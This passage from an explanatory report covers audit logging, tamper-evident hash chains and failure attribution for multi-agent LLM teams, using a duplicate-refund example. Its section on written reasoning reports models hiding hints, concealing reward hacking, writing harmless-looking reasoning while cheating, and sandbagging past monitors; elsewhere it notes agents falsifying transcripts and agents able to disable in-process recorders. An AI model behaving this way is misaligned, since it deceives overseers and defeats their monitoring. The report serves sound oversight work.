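Many programs log in free text, with lines such as "refund sent for 9021". *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compared searches of a plain log and a structured one after planting failures in both. In a search for the safety rule that had checked a destructive command, a text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by labelled field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and used a very basic plain log, so a mature product would probably do better than their text search. Even so, an investigator who wants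 to find every refund made under one permission needs a log with a field for permissions.

The entry for the second refund on order 9021 might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:06 on Tuesday |
| Agent instance | payments-1 |
| Principal | Ana, through the orchestrator |
| Task | Complaint 417 |
| Parent event | The orchestrator's request for the refund |
| Authority used | Permission 88: one refund of up to £60 on order 9021, until 10:15 |
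| Input | Hash of the text in the model's context, and where to find the text |
| Memory read or written | None |
| Tool call | Refund £60 on order 9021 |
| Result | Paid; total refunded on this order is now £120 |
| Versions | Model, instructions, agent software and refund tool |

The authority field holds the permission's number rather than the access token, because someone reading the log could copy the token. The result comes from the payment system, since an agent's own description of what it did may be wrong. In this case, the new total of £120 would have shown within seconds that something had gone wrong.

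Bindschaedler and colleagues record both the call a model proposes and the call that runs, since the two can differ, along with the rule that allowed or blocked the call. If a person approved the call, the record also includes who that person was, when they approved it, and the wording they saw. The wording matters because approval screens simplify requests. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, give the example of a request labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a live database. Someone who approved the request based on that label didn't knowingly approve the change.

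The input field matters most for explaining why an agent did something, because the model works only from the text in its context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes logging an entry each time information moves into or out of that context. When the software assembles a context, the entry lists hashes of the instruction files, the tool descriptions and the memories it retrieved. When an agent writes to memory, the entry identifies the writer, the sources and the result of any check. When the software shortens a session, the entry lists the standing instructions and identifiers that the summary kept or dropped, and points to the full transcript. Summer Yue could only infer that compaction had removed her instruction to the email agent, but with such an entry she could have checked.

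### Linking the entries of several agents

Suppose every agent in Ana's team keeps its own complete log. The payments agent's log contains an instruction from the orchestrator and a payment. The orchestrator's log contains a question, an answer and an instruction. Each of the three copies of the records agent has answered dozens of questions that morning. To reconstruct the events behind complaint 417, Ana has to match entries by time and wording, and the clocks on different machines may disagree by a few seconds. If two copies answered questions about order 9021 within the same minute, she may be unable to tell which answer led to the payment.

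*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a real system in which five of the agents each keep their own log of model and tool calls. Anyone following a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. As a remedy, the paper suggests passing shared identifiers with each message between agents.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, provides those identifiers. Its basic unit is the span, which *A²E* (2026) describes as an operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. Every span has an identifier of its own. It also carries a trace identifier, which all the spans in one task share, and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. For Ana's team, the links would form as follows:

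1. Ana's request starts a new trace, and the software gives it an identifier.
2. When the orchestrator sends a question to records-2, its software attaches the trace identifier and the identifier of the sending span to the message.
3. The software that runs records-2 reads both identifiers. It puts the trace identifier in its own spans and names the orchestrator's span as the parent.
4. Every later handover works the same way.

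*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records one span for sending a message and another for receiving it. If a message goes missing or arrives late, an investigator can tell which side of the handover to examine.

With these links, the history of complaint 417 consists of seven connected events:

| Event | Time | Who | What happened | Follows from |
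|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Monday 09:12 | records-0 | Writes the note "no refund issued" | Monday's review |
| E1 | Tuesday 10:00 | Ana | Asks the team to resolve complaint 417 | – |
| E2 | 10:01 | Orchestrator | Asks records-2 whether order 9021 has had a refund | E1 |
| E3 | 10:02 | records-2 | Reads the note | E2 and E0 |
| E4 | 10:02 | records-2 | Answers "no refund issued" | E3 |
| E5 | 10:05 | Orchestrator | Asks the payments agent to refund £60 | E4 |
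| E6 | 10:06 | payments-1 | Refunds £60 | E5 |

Ana can start at E6 and follow the last column back to the note in four steps. The colleague's refund on Monday afternoon is missing because he made it in the payment system without using an agent. Ana has to get it from that system's records, and she knows to look there from the £120 total in E6.

The table simplifies OpenTelemetry a little. A span has only one parent, and E0 belongs to Monday's trace, so the software would connect E3 to E0 with an additional reference called a link. It would also normally place E5 under the orchestrator's span and link it to E4. Parent connections and links show the order in which steps led to one another, but they can't show which part of a long context made the model choose as it did.

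OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common names for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the type of operation, so that one tool can read logs from many products. They leave out the text of messages by default, so unless someone switches it on, E3 will show that records-2 read something but not what the note contained. The conventions still have the status "Development", and OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, advises treating the names for agents as provisional, so Ana's engineers should record which version they used. They would also have to add their own fields for the principal, the permission and the memory entry.

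### Who should write the log

An agent shouldn't be the only source of information about what it did. A model can write "I checked the refunds table" when it didn't, and an attacker who controls the model can make it write anything. In a July 2026 incident, described in the section on supervision, agents falsified transcripts.

The gateway that checks tool calls is a better recorder, because it handles each call before anything happens and receives the result afterwards. It doesn't handle every event, so the memory store has to record E0 and E3, and the message system has to record E2, E4 and E5. A program between the agents and the model provider can record what each model received and returned. The payment system also keeps its own log. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, notes that logs kept by whoever runs the agent help explain its overall behaviour, while a tool provider's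 logs give more insight into the tool's effects.

All these recorders must be outside the agent's reach. Zou and colleagues criticise governance products because even leading ones run in the same process as the agent they govern. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for instance, offers "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". An agent that can run code in that process may be able to switch the recorder off. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the log on another machine, and the agent's software holds neither the keys nor the rules.

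Zou and colleagues also point out that software which inspects only the details of a tool call can miss what the tool does next, such as starting a second program. *AgentLoupe* (2026) records activity in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must use to open files and network connections. It labels each exchange with a model and passes that label on to the programs, files and connections the agent then uses. If Monday's note were a file, its label would connect it to records-0 even if a different process opened it on Tuesday. The labels would remain even if the agent left out its trace identifiers. But each kernel handles activity only on its own machine, so a company would need this software on every machine its agents use.

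Trace identifiers can be abused because the agent's software sends the messages that contain them. A hijacked payments agent could attach its refund to somebody else's task. The gateway can prevent this by comparing the trace with the task named in the signed token and refusing the call if they differ.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

Keeping the log away from the agents doesn't protect it from people with administrator rights. An engineer might change E3 so that records-2 appears to have read the refunds table. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

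Let e(i) be the entry numbered i, and H the hash calculation described at the start of this report. The software stores with each entry a value calculated from that entry and the previous value:

**h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))**

E0 has no predecessor, so the calculation starts from a fixed word. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "GENESIS". The first values for complaint 417 are therefore:

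- h(0) = H("GENESIS", E0)
- h(1) = H(h(0), E1)
- h(2) = H(h(1), E2)
- h(3) = H(h(2), E3)
- h(4) = H(h(3), E4)

Replacing h(3) in the last line with its definition gives h(4) = H(H(h(2), E3), E4). So h(4) depends on the content of E3, and the same substitution shows that h(5) and h(6) do too.

| Value | After the engineer changes E3 |
|---|---|
| h(0), h(1), h(2) | The same, because they depend only on E0, E1 and E2 |
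| h(3) | Different, because E3 is different |
| h(4) | Different, although E4 is the same, because h(3) is different |
| h(5), h(6) | Different, for the same reason |

To check the log, a program recalculates every value from the beginning and compares it with the stored one. If the engineer changed only E3, the comparison fails at h(3). If he also replaced the stored h(3), it fails at h(4). To hide the change, he must recalculate every value from h(3) to h(6), which needs no secret and takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain therefore reveals the change only if someone he doesn't control kept a copy of h(3) or any later value.

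The software must always convert an entry to exactly the same characters, since writing the amount as "60" once and "60.0" another time would change the hash and raise a false alarm. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a format that fixes the order of the fields and the form of the numbers. A chain puts all entries in a single sequence, even when agents work at the same time. E3 might come right after an unrelated payment, so investigators still need the parent links to establish what led to what.

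### Proving one entry among a million

Checking a chain requires every entry in it. If an outside auditor questions one payment in a log of a million entries, the company has to give her all of them or ask her to trust its own check. A Merkle tree lets her check that payment's entry without seeing the others.

The software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, is left. The seven events of complaint 417 don't divide evenly into pairs, so Bindschaedler and colleagues' program would use the last one twice to make eight. Suppose the auditor received the root on Tuesday and now wants to check E3:

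1. She hashes E3 herself.
2. The company gives her the hash of E2. She combines it with her own and obtains the hash of that pair.
3. The company gives her the hash of the pair E0 and E1, which she combines with her result to get the hash of the first four events.
4. The company gives her the hash of the other four. She combines the two halves and compares the result with the root.

If they match, E3 is the entry the company had on Tuesday. She needed three hashes from the company and didn't have to see any other entry. Three are enough because the log has eight entries, and 8 = 2³. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with the usual 32-byte hash.

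Bindschaedler and colleagues build a tree for every 100 events and link the roots in a separate chain. They tested this design by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions, but missed them at the final entry because no later entry depended on it. The trees exposed those as well. When the researchers created a second, internally consistent version of the log, only comparing its roots with roots stored elsewhere exposed it. Most of this follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that their program does the calculation correctly.

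### What hashes miss

A hash can't reveal that an event was never recorded. If the payments agent reached the payment system without passing through the gateway, the gateway's log would lack the refund and still pass every check. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues don't make completeness a goal of their system. A company can catch some omissions by comparing independent logs, because a refund that appears in the payment system's records but not in the gateway's must have taken another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then confirm that nobody had disabled the recording code, though they haven't yet built this.

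An entry can also be false when the software writes it. An attacker who takes over the recorder can add invented events with valid hashes. Computer security researchers explained in 1999 that a log can protect the entries it held before an attacker took over the machine, but cannot guarantee those it receives afterwards. Even a recorder that has not been compromised can store a falsehood, as in E4, which accurately records an answer that was wrong.

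The company can detect that someone has replaced a whole chain only if it regularly deposits the latest hash with a witness that its own administrators can't influence. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits and recommend a public blockchain only for organisations that never agreed on a witness (see the section on teams that span several organisations). An outside auditor or a timestamping service can also hold the hashes. The interval between deposits limits how much anyone can rewrite unnoticed. With one event per second and a deposit every 100 events, an attacker can alter at most the last 100 seconds of the log. The witness should also raise an alarm when deposits stop, because an operator could delay them to rewrite a longer period.

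Finally, the company can't recover lost entries from their hashes. The witness can prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Developers disagree about whether to log it. *AgentTrace* (2026) stores it inside the span of the operation it accompanies. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between model versions, it may contain private information, and the model provider's contract may forbid storing it.

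An agent's reasoning can show things that its actions don't. E3 and E4 show that records-2 read the note and then answered. If its reasoning included "the note settles this, so there is no need to open the refunds table", Ana would learn that the agent had considered opening the table and decided not to. She could then change the agent's instructions instead of investigating whether it had access to the table. Reasoning can also reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its monitor of model reasoning would probably have caught the July 2026 incident if the monitor had been running.

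But the text may not match what produced the action. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen:

- The model settles on an answer early and then writes a plausible justification for it.
- The model needs the extra steps of computation that writing gives it, but the words don't describe that computation.
- The model hides information in its choice of words, where a reader won't notice it.

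Researchers have tests for each. To test the justifications, they plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that when Anthropic researchers planted hints pointing to wrong answers, the models followed them but frequently left them out of their reasoning. In a related test, models learned to exploit a flaw in how their answers were scored, and The Decoder reports that they disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. To find computation that the words don't describe, researchers alter the reasoning and check whether the model does worse, as it should if it relies on what is written. To find hidden information, they reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording must have carried information.

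A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor without faithfully describing the model's computation, because the monitor needs only enough information to notice misconduct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews research which found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. The evidence for monitoring reasoning is therefore stronger for a long, difficult plan than for a short step, such as trusting one note.

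Training can make the text less informative. Suppose a developer rewards a model for completing tasks and penalises reasoning that mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained this way kept cheating but wrote harmless-looking reasoning. In another experiment, a penalty on particular phrases led models to express the same reasoning in code. Some models learned not to mention their misconduct after training only on documents that described a monitor.

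Developers can apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts of Anthropic's Mythos model to the software that calculated its reward. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The exposure weakens the assumption that training didn't teach these models to hide anything, though it doesn't prove that they learned to.

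All three leading developers reported in 2026 that their models' written reasoning was harder to use as evidence or could become so. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and that Astra misbehaves less often overall than its predecessor. It concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version, and that Google DeepMind called monitoring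 Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" but found its reasoning still legible. Each company used its own tests, so the results don't show whose models are easiest to monitor.

Some companies can't log the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of it to customers. Whether a company receives the full reasoning or a summary, it should label the text as the model's own account and compare it with entries from other recorders. If records-2 wrote that it had checked the refunds table but the database recorded no such read, Ana should believe the database.

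### Storage, privacy and control

The entries themselves are small. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, a complete entry took 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds to record, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for a plain one. A million complete entries would fill about half a gigabyte. The text that models read takes up far more space. If an agent with a 400-kilobyte context calls its model 50 times during a task, storing every input in full takes 20 megabytes, most of it repeated. The software can instead store each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash.

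Chan and colleagues would match the level of detail to the risk, from summaries or samples up to a complete record of an agent in a high-risk setting. Ana's company might store everything about payments but only summaries when an agent sorts old cases. Sampling could miss a task that looks routine but later matters, like Monday's review of complaint 417.

Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. Some harms appear only long after an agent has stopped. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes visible only across many decisions. Investigators may need logs that outlast the agent to find such a pattern. But a complaint log contains customers' names, addresses and purchases. Data protection law may require the company to delete these details, while other laws, discussed in the section on testing, require it to keep records. One compromise is to delete the text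 after a few months and keep the times, identifiers and links for years.

Deleting part of a hash chain would normally break it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by keeping the encrypted text separate and calculating the chain from hashes of the text. When the retention period ends, the software clears the text, leaves the rest of the entry in place, and adds a new entry to record the deletion. The chain still passes its checks. However, the leftover hash can reveal a short text such as a telephone number, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a random value to the text before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the text, prevents this.

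Encryption can also limit what an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own key, which the software derives from a key for the whole batch. An auditor who investigates three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can't work out the others. But if a court forces the company to hand over the batch key, every entry in the batch becomes readable. The company also can't delete an entry by destroying only its key, because the software can derive that key again from the batch key.

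Access rules have to cover the company's own staff as well. Chan and colleagues would limit how many records each reader gets and how detailed they are. A manager who wants to know how many refunds the team made needs only totals. An investigator might see entries without customers' names, and get a name only after giving a reason that an independent person accepts. The log also records employees' work. It shows when Ana started each task and how long she took to approve a payment, so her employer could use it to measure her performance, even though it was set up to check the agents.

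These concerns grow when one provider runs agents for thousands of companies. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through a few providers. They suggest that trusts acting for users could decide how the data are used.

Whoever holds the log also decides what others learn from it. If the customer in complaint 417 disputed what had happened, the company could give him E1 and E6 and withhold the rest. A Merkle proof would confirm that both entries were genuine, but not that they were the only relevant ones. Numbered entries and parent links help because E6 lists E5 as its parent, so the customer can ask to see E5.

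## Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Failure attribution means finding which agent, and which of its steps, caused a task to fail. In complaint 417 the harm appeared at E6, when the payments agent brought the total refunded on a £60 order to £120. But the payments agent had a valid permission and did what the orchestrator asked, so correcting it may not be the best remedy. Ana can see the order of events in the linked log, but she still has to work out which of them caused the harm.

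### The test for a decisive step

Most research on this problem uses a counterfactual test from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). An investigator takes a failed run and imagines correcting one agent's mistake at one step, with everything before that step unchanged. If the task would then have succeeded, the mistake is a decisive error.

Let τ be the run as it happened, and τ′(i, t) the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. The mistake is decisive if

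**Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0**

When several steps in one run meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the same rule.

The table applies the test to complaint 417. It leaves out E1 because that was Ana's own request, and E3 because reading the note did no harm until records-2 relied on it.

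| Event | Possible correction | Would it have prevented the second refund? | Was the original step a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0: records-0 writes the note | Add a source and an expiry time | Only if records-2 then checked again | The note was true, and no rule required an expiry time |
| E2: the orchestrator asks about refunds | Ask for the amount in the refunds table | Yes | Only if the orchestrator should specify the source |
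| E4: records-2 answers from the note | Open the refunds table before answering | Yes | Yes, if its job is to report the current position |
| E5: the orchestrator requests the refund | Ask for confirmation first | Yes | Only if the orchestrator should verify answers |
| E6: payments-1 pays | Check how much can still be refunded | Yes | Only if this agent should check |

The outdated note, the decision to trust it and the missing check before payment are therefore all candidates. Choosing among them requires knowing what each agent was supposed to do, which we can't determine from the log alone. If Ana's team has no rule about expiry times or about how to word a question, the earliest mistake is the answer at E4.

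The result for E0 also depends on what the investigator assumes about the later steps. Zhang and colleagues adjust them so that they are correct too. Adding an expiry time at E0 would then save the task, because records-2 would notice it and check the table. *Error-Propagation Modeling* instead lets the run continue from the correction without adjusting the later steps. In that case, records-2 might ignore the expiry time, and the task would still fail.

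*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and misses it, the missed check is the decisive step. If the company had told the orchestrator to confirm every answer about refunds before requesting a payment, the decisive step would move from E4 to E5, even though the agents had acted in exactly the same way.

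In Ana's team nobody had that job, so the missing check is a gap in the design of the task, not a mistake by any agent. An investigator who looks only for a faulty step can overlook it, because the log has no entry for a check that never happened.

### Causing a failure and answering for it

Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution, which identifies the agent that brought about an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies who authorised that agent's action. Causal attribution can succeed while principal attribution fails if agents share an account, if no record links an agent to its owner, or if an agent serves several people and nobody records whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues consider all three problems avoidable with existing technology.

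*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent teams, warns that studies often mix up where a failure becomes visible, what triggered it, and who should bear responsibility. In complaint 417, the failure became visible at E6, and the trigger was probably the answer at E4. Responsibility rests with people. Ana answers for the task as principal, but an engineer may have written the instructions that let records-2 rely on a note, and a manager may have approved the use of shared notes for payment decisions.

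The colleague who refunded the order on Monday without updating the note was also a cause. An investigator who applies the test only to the agents' log can't identify him. But it would be unfair to hold him responsible for a note he may not have known about. A causal finding shows where a change would have made a difference, and the company's rules determine who should have made that change.

### Can a language model find the step?

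Reading logs by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 agent teams. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for a particular question. People designed the remaining team, Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and specialists for tasks such as web browsing. The questions come from two benchmarks of practical research tasks.

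Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. This took about 84 hours, or just under half an hour per failure. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until they agreed, so some of the dataset's "correct" answers are negotiated judgements.

The researchers compared three methods:

- In the whole-log method, the model reads the complete log and names an agent and a step.
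- In the step-by-step method, the model reads one more entry at a time and stops at the first one it considers a decisive mistake.
- In the halving method, the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step is left.

Finding the failed step by halving would take at most three decisions for the seven events of complaint 417, but one wrong decision early on would permanently rule out the right step.

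The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the main model in the study. Each figure is the average of four tests, covering both kinds of team with and without the correct answer to the team's question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The model named the responsible agent most accurately when it could compare every agent's behaviour in the whole log, but it then did worse than chance at finding the step. Reading the log in small portions made it slightly better at finding the step. A combined method used the whole log to choose an agent and then went through only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One logs, this method found the right step in 12.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone, but it processed about 70% more text.

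All three methods did poorly on long logs, and in the longest, with 93 to 130 steps, their accuracy at finding the exact step was close to 0%. They were more useful for narrowing the search. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the right one in 43% of cases, which could save an investigator a lot of reading in a log of 100 steps. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. A company could use that result to decide which agent to improve, even though the model was often wrong about individual cases.

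GPT-4o is now an old model, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and neither was consistently better.

### How much fuller records help

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent produced, but not the full text it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log. Similarly, if Ana sees only the answer "no refund issued" in complaint 417, she can't tell whether records-2 relied on the note or opened the refunds table and misread it. She could find out from the input to E4.

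To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant. They ran three agent systems 380 times and collected the 220 runs that failed. For every step, they recorded the agent's full input and output and any available tool results. They also kept metadata describing the agents' instructions, their tools and the system's structure, along with a working copy of each system that investigators can rerun.

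They then had a model look through the records, removing parts of the records to see what difference this made. In these tests, they also gave the model the correct outcome of the task.

| Records available to the model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
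| All of these, and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

Complete records raised the share of steps identified correctly from 17% to 30%, the 76% improvement the paper reports. This is good evidence for including an input field in a behavioural log. Complete records helped less with identifying the agent, probably because an agent's role is often apparent from its outputs. Even with complete records, the model still chose the wrong step in two out of three cases.

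Re-running the system helped less than one might expect. The model proposed a step as the source of the failure, then restarted the run from that point with a correction and compared the outcomes. This comes closest to carrying out the counterfactual test. A model that only reads a log is estimating the test's result, as *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges about its own method. A single re-run can also mislead, because agents may behave differently each time. For complaint 417, Ana's engineers would also need a simulated payment system, because re-running the agents on the real one could issue a third refund.

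Early faults were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The model located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan or a wrongly assigned task may cause no visible trouble until much later, whereas a late mistake often leaves an error message or a contradiction nearby. Most of Magentic-One's decisive steps came early, so this weakness affects many of the faults an investigator of such a team would need to find.

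The benchmark covers only three systems, and one of them is a single agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Its scores can't be compared with Who&When scores because the two benchmarks use different logs and labelling rules.

### Turning a log into a causal graph

A log lists events by time, but the event just before a failure often has nothing to do with it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present a program called CHIEF that reorganises the log before looking for the cause. It works as follows:

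1. A language model divides the run into subtasks, using solved examples of similar tasks as a guide, and checks the division against the log.
2. Within each subtask, the model sorts each agent's entries into what it observed, what it reasoned, what it did and what resulted.
3. The program links subtasks, agents and individual steps. The links between steps show which output became which input.
4. For each subtask, the model writes a standard that a correct result should have met, including the evidence it needed.
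5. Starting from the end, the program looks for subtasks that fell short of their standard, then for the agents responsible, and then for their faulty steps.
6. For each suspect step, it checks whether the error began there or came from an earlier step. It also drops errors that the team later corrected.

Step 6 includes a rule for repeated failures. If the orchestrator keeps sending the same instruction despite error messages, the program attributes the failure to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator tries sensible alternatives and another agent keeps failing, the program attributes the failure to that agent.

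For complaint 417, the outcome would depend largely on the standard written in step 4. If the standard for the records subtask is "the amount refunded, confirmed in the payment system", the answer at E4 fails. If the standard is only "an answer supported by the team's records", the answer passes because the note supports it. The program might then miss the mistake or flag the wrong event.

On the algorithm-assembled teams in Who&When, CHIEF named the right agent in 76.8% of cases and the right step in 52.0%. On the longer Magentic-One logs, the figures were 77.6% and 29.3%. In both sets of results, CHIEF had the correct answer to the team's question. In the researchers' comparison, CHIEF beat eight other methods on every measure except finding the right step in the Magentic-One logs. A method that re-runs each failed task many times and compares the runs statistically did so in 41.4% of cases,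 but it processed nearly eight times as much text as CHIEF.

The graph alone isn't enough. A model given the graph without steps 4 to 6 found more of the decisive steps in the Magentic-One logs than a model given the plain log, but it named the right agent less often (38% compared with 50%). The researchers suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed the model.

Wang and colleagues tested CHIEF only on Who&When, and the solved examples it uses come from the same two benchmarks as that dataset's questions. They excluded examples from the task under evaluation. However, a company with unusual work may have no comparable library of solved tasks. The model can also produce false links, which then carry into the diagnosis. Ana's team avoids some of this risk because its software records parent links as events happen, so nobody has to infer them later.

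### Several causes, several reasonable answers

CHIEF and the tests described so far look for one agent and one step. Real failures can have several causes that depend on one another, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure. *ASCon* (2026) treats the correct answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and error types.

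Experts can also disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may have different ideas of how to do the task properly. One expert might blame records-2 for trusting the note, while another expects an orchestrator to verify anything that leads to a payment. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps several experts' judgements instead of reducing them to one. Each expert explains why a step was wrong and what the agent should have done, and the benchmark separates steps that every expert marked from those that only some did.

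*MAESTRO* (2026) also found that models could disagree on the detailed cause of a failure, after giving three additional models the same final responses and correct answers. A confident diagnosis from one model therefore still needs checking. If Ana's investigation identifies both E4 and E5, she should report both, because correcting either would have prevented the second refund.

### Which failures the four requirements could prevent

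The best-known classification of failures in agent teams is MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and others that describes 14 types of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of each category, based on more than 200 recorded runs of seven systems. The study didn't measure how the four requirements would affect typical failures, so the last two columns of the table are a judgement.

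| Category | Share | Failures the requirements could prevent | Failures they would mainly help to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and task design | 41.8% | An agent acts outside its role (authority), repeats finished steps or loses the history of its work (memory) | An agent disregards the task's instructions |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | An agent restarts a conversation and loses its context (memory) | An agent drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores a colleague's input or doesn't ask for clarification |
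| Checking and finishing | 21.3% | An agent approves a result because of an outdated record (memory) | An agent stops too early or checks a result badly |

Task design and checking together account for 63% of the failures. The requirements could prevent some failures in every category, but the published shares don't show how many. Most of the listed types depend on how well people designed the task and how well the agents carried it out. A log helps people diagnose these failures but doesn't make them less likely.

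Complaint 417 shows why the categories can't simply be divided into preventable and unpreventable. It belongs under checking, because nobody confirmed the refund status before the payment. But managed memory would also have prevented it, by not allowing a payment based on the old note. Better task design would have prevented it too, if the orchestrator's instructions had required checking the refunds table.

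The taxonomy probably understates the value of identity and authority. It describes how teams fail at their tasks, so it might not include cases where an agent completes its task but leaks a customer's address. The mix of failures also varies with the team's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found no counterpart to three MAST failure types, including step repetition and lost conversation history, in teams where each agent keeps its own context.

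*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and others concluded that stronger models alone would not remove all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the study also tried clearer roles and different ways of coordinating agents, and that these measures were not enough on their own. The systems in the study are at least a year old, so the shares may be different today.

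### Harm with no decisive step

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but hard to interpret. Better logs and better analysis help with both. The third is the case mentioned at the start, in which many reasonable actions add up to a harm. They call this diffuse causation.

Suppose Ana's company can afford £10,000 in refunds a month. Her agents handle 300 justified complaints in a month and refund £40 on each, for a total of £12,000. Every refund follows the rules. If an investigator removes any one of them, the total is £11,960, which is still over budget, so no single refund passes the test for a decisive error.

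Removing 50 refunds would bring the total down to £10,000, but any 50 of the 300 would do, so this doesn't single out any agent. Some researchers divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that bases each participant's share on the average difference it makes across all possible groups. Here, every refund would receive an equal share, which is fair but doesn't help Ana decide what to change. The useful correction is a monthly limit on the whole team's refunds, which no individual agent could have set.

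The harm can also build up as agents change how they interpret a rule. Suppose the team may refund damaged goods, and its agents consult earlier decisions in the shared notes. One agent refunds a scratched lamp. Another treats a crushed box as similar damage, and a third extends this to a parcel that arrived late. A month later, the team refunds almost any complaint, though each decision was close to the ones before it. Reid and colleagues call this process shared-understanding drift, and note that it can happen without an initial error. They recommend preventing it by defining key terms in the task instructions and checking results against the original task.

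Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who will be accountable for failures with no single cause, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards. The accountable person can be the system's owner, the person who approves certain actions, or the person in charge of a particular safeguard. High-impact cases may also need human review.

For the refund budget, the company could make its finance manager accountable for the monthly total and Ana accountable for the definition of "damaged". If they are to prevent mistakes and not just be blamed for them, the finance manager must be able to see the running total and stop further refunds, and Ana must be able to review a sample of decisions and correct the notes.

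### A short investigation procedure

Ana could investigate a failure in eight steps:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the log, check its hashes, and save the versions of the models, instructions and shared notes in use at the time. Stop any agent that could repeat the harm.
2. **Define the failure.** Write down what happened and what success would have looked like. For complaint 417, success means that refunds on order 9021 total no more than £60.
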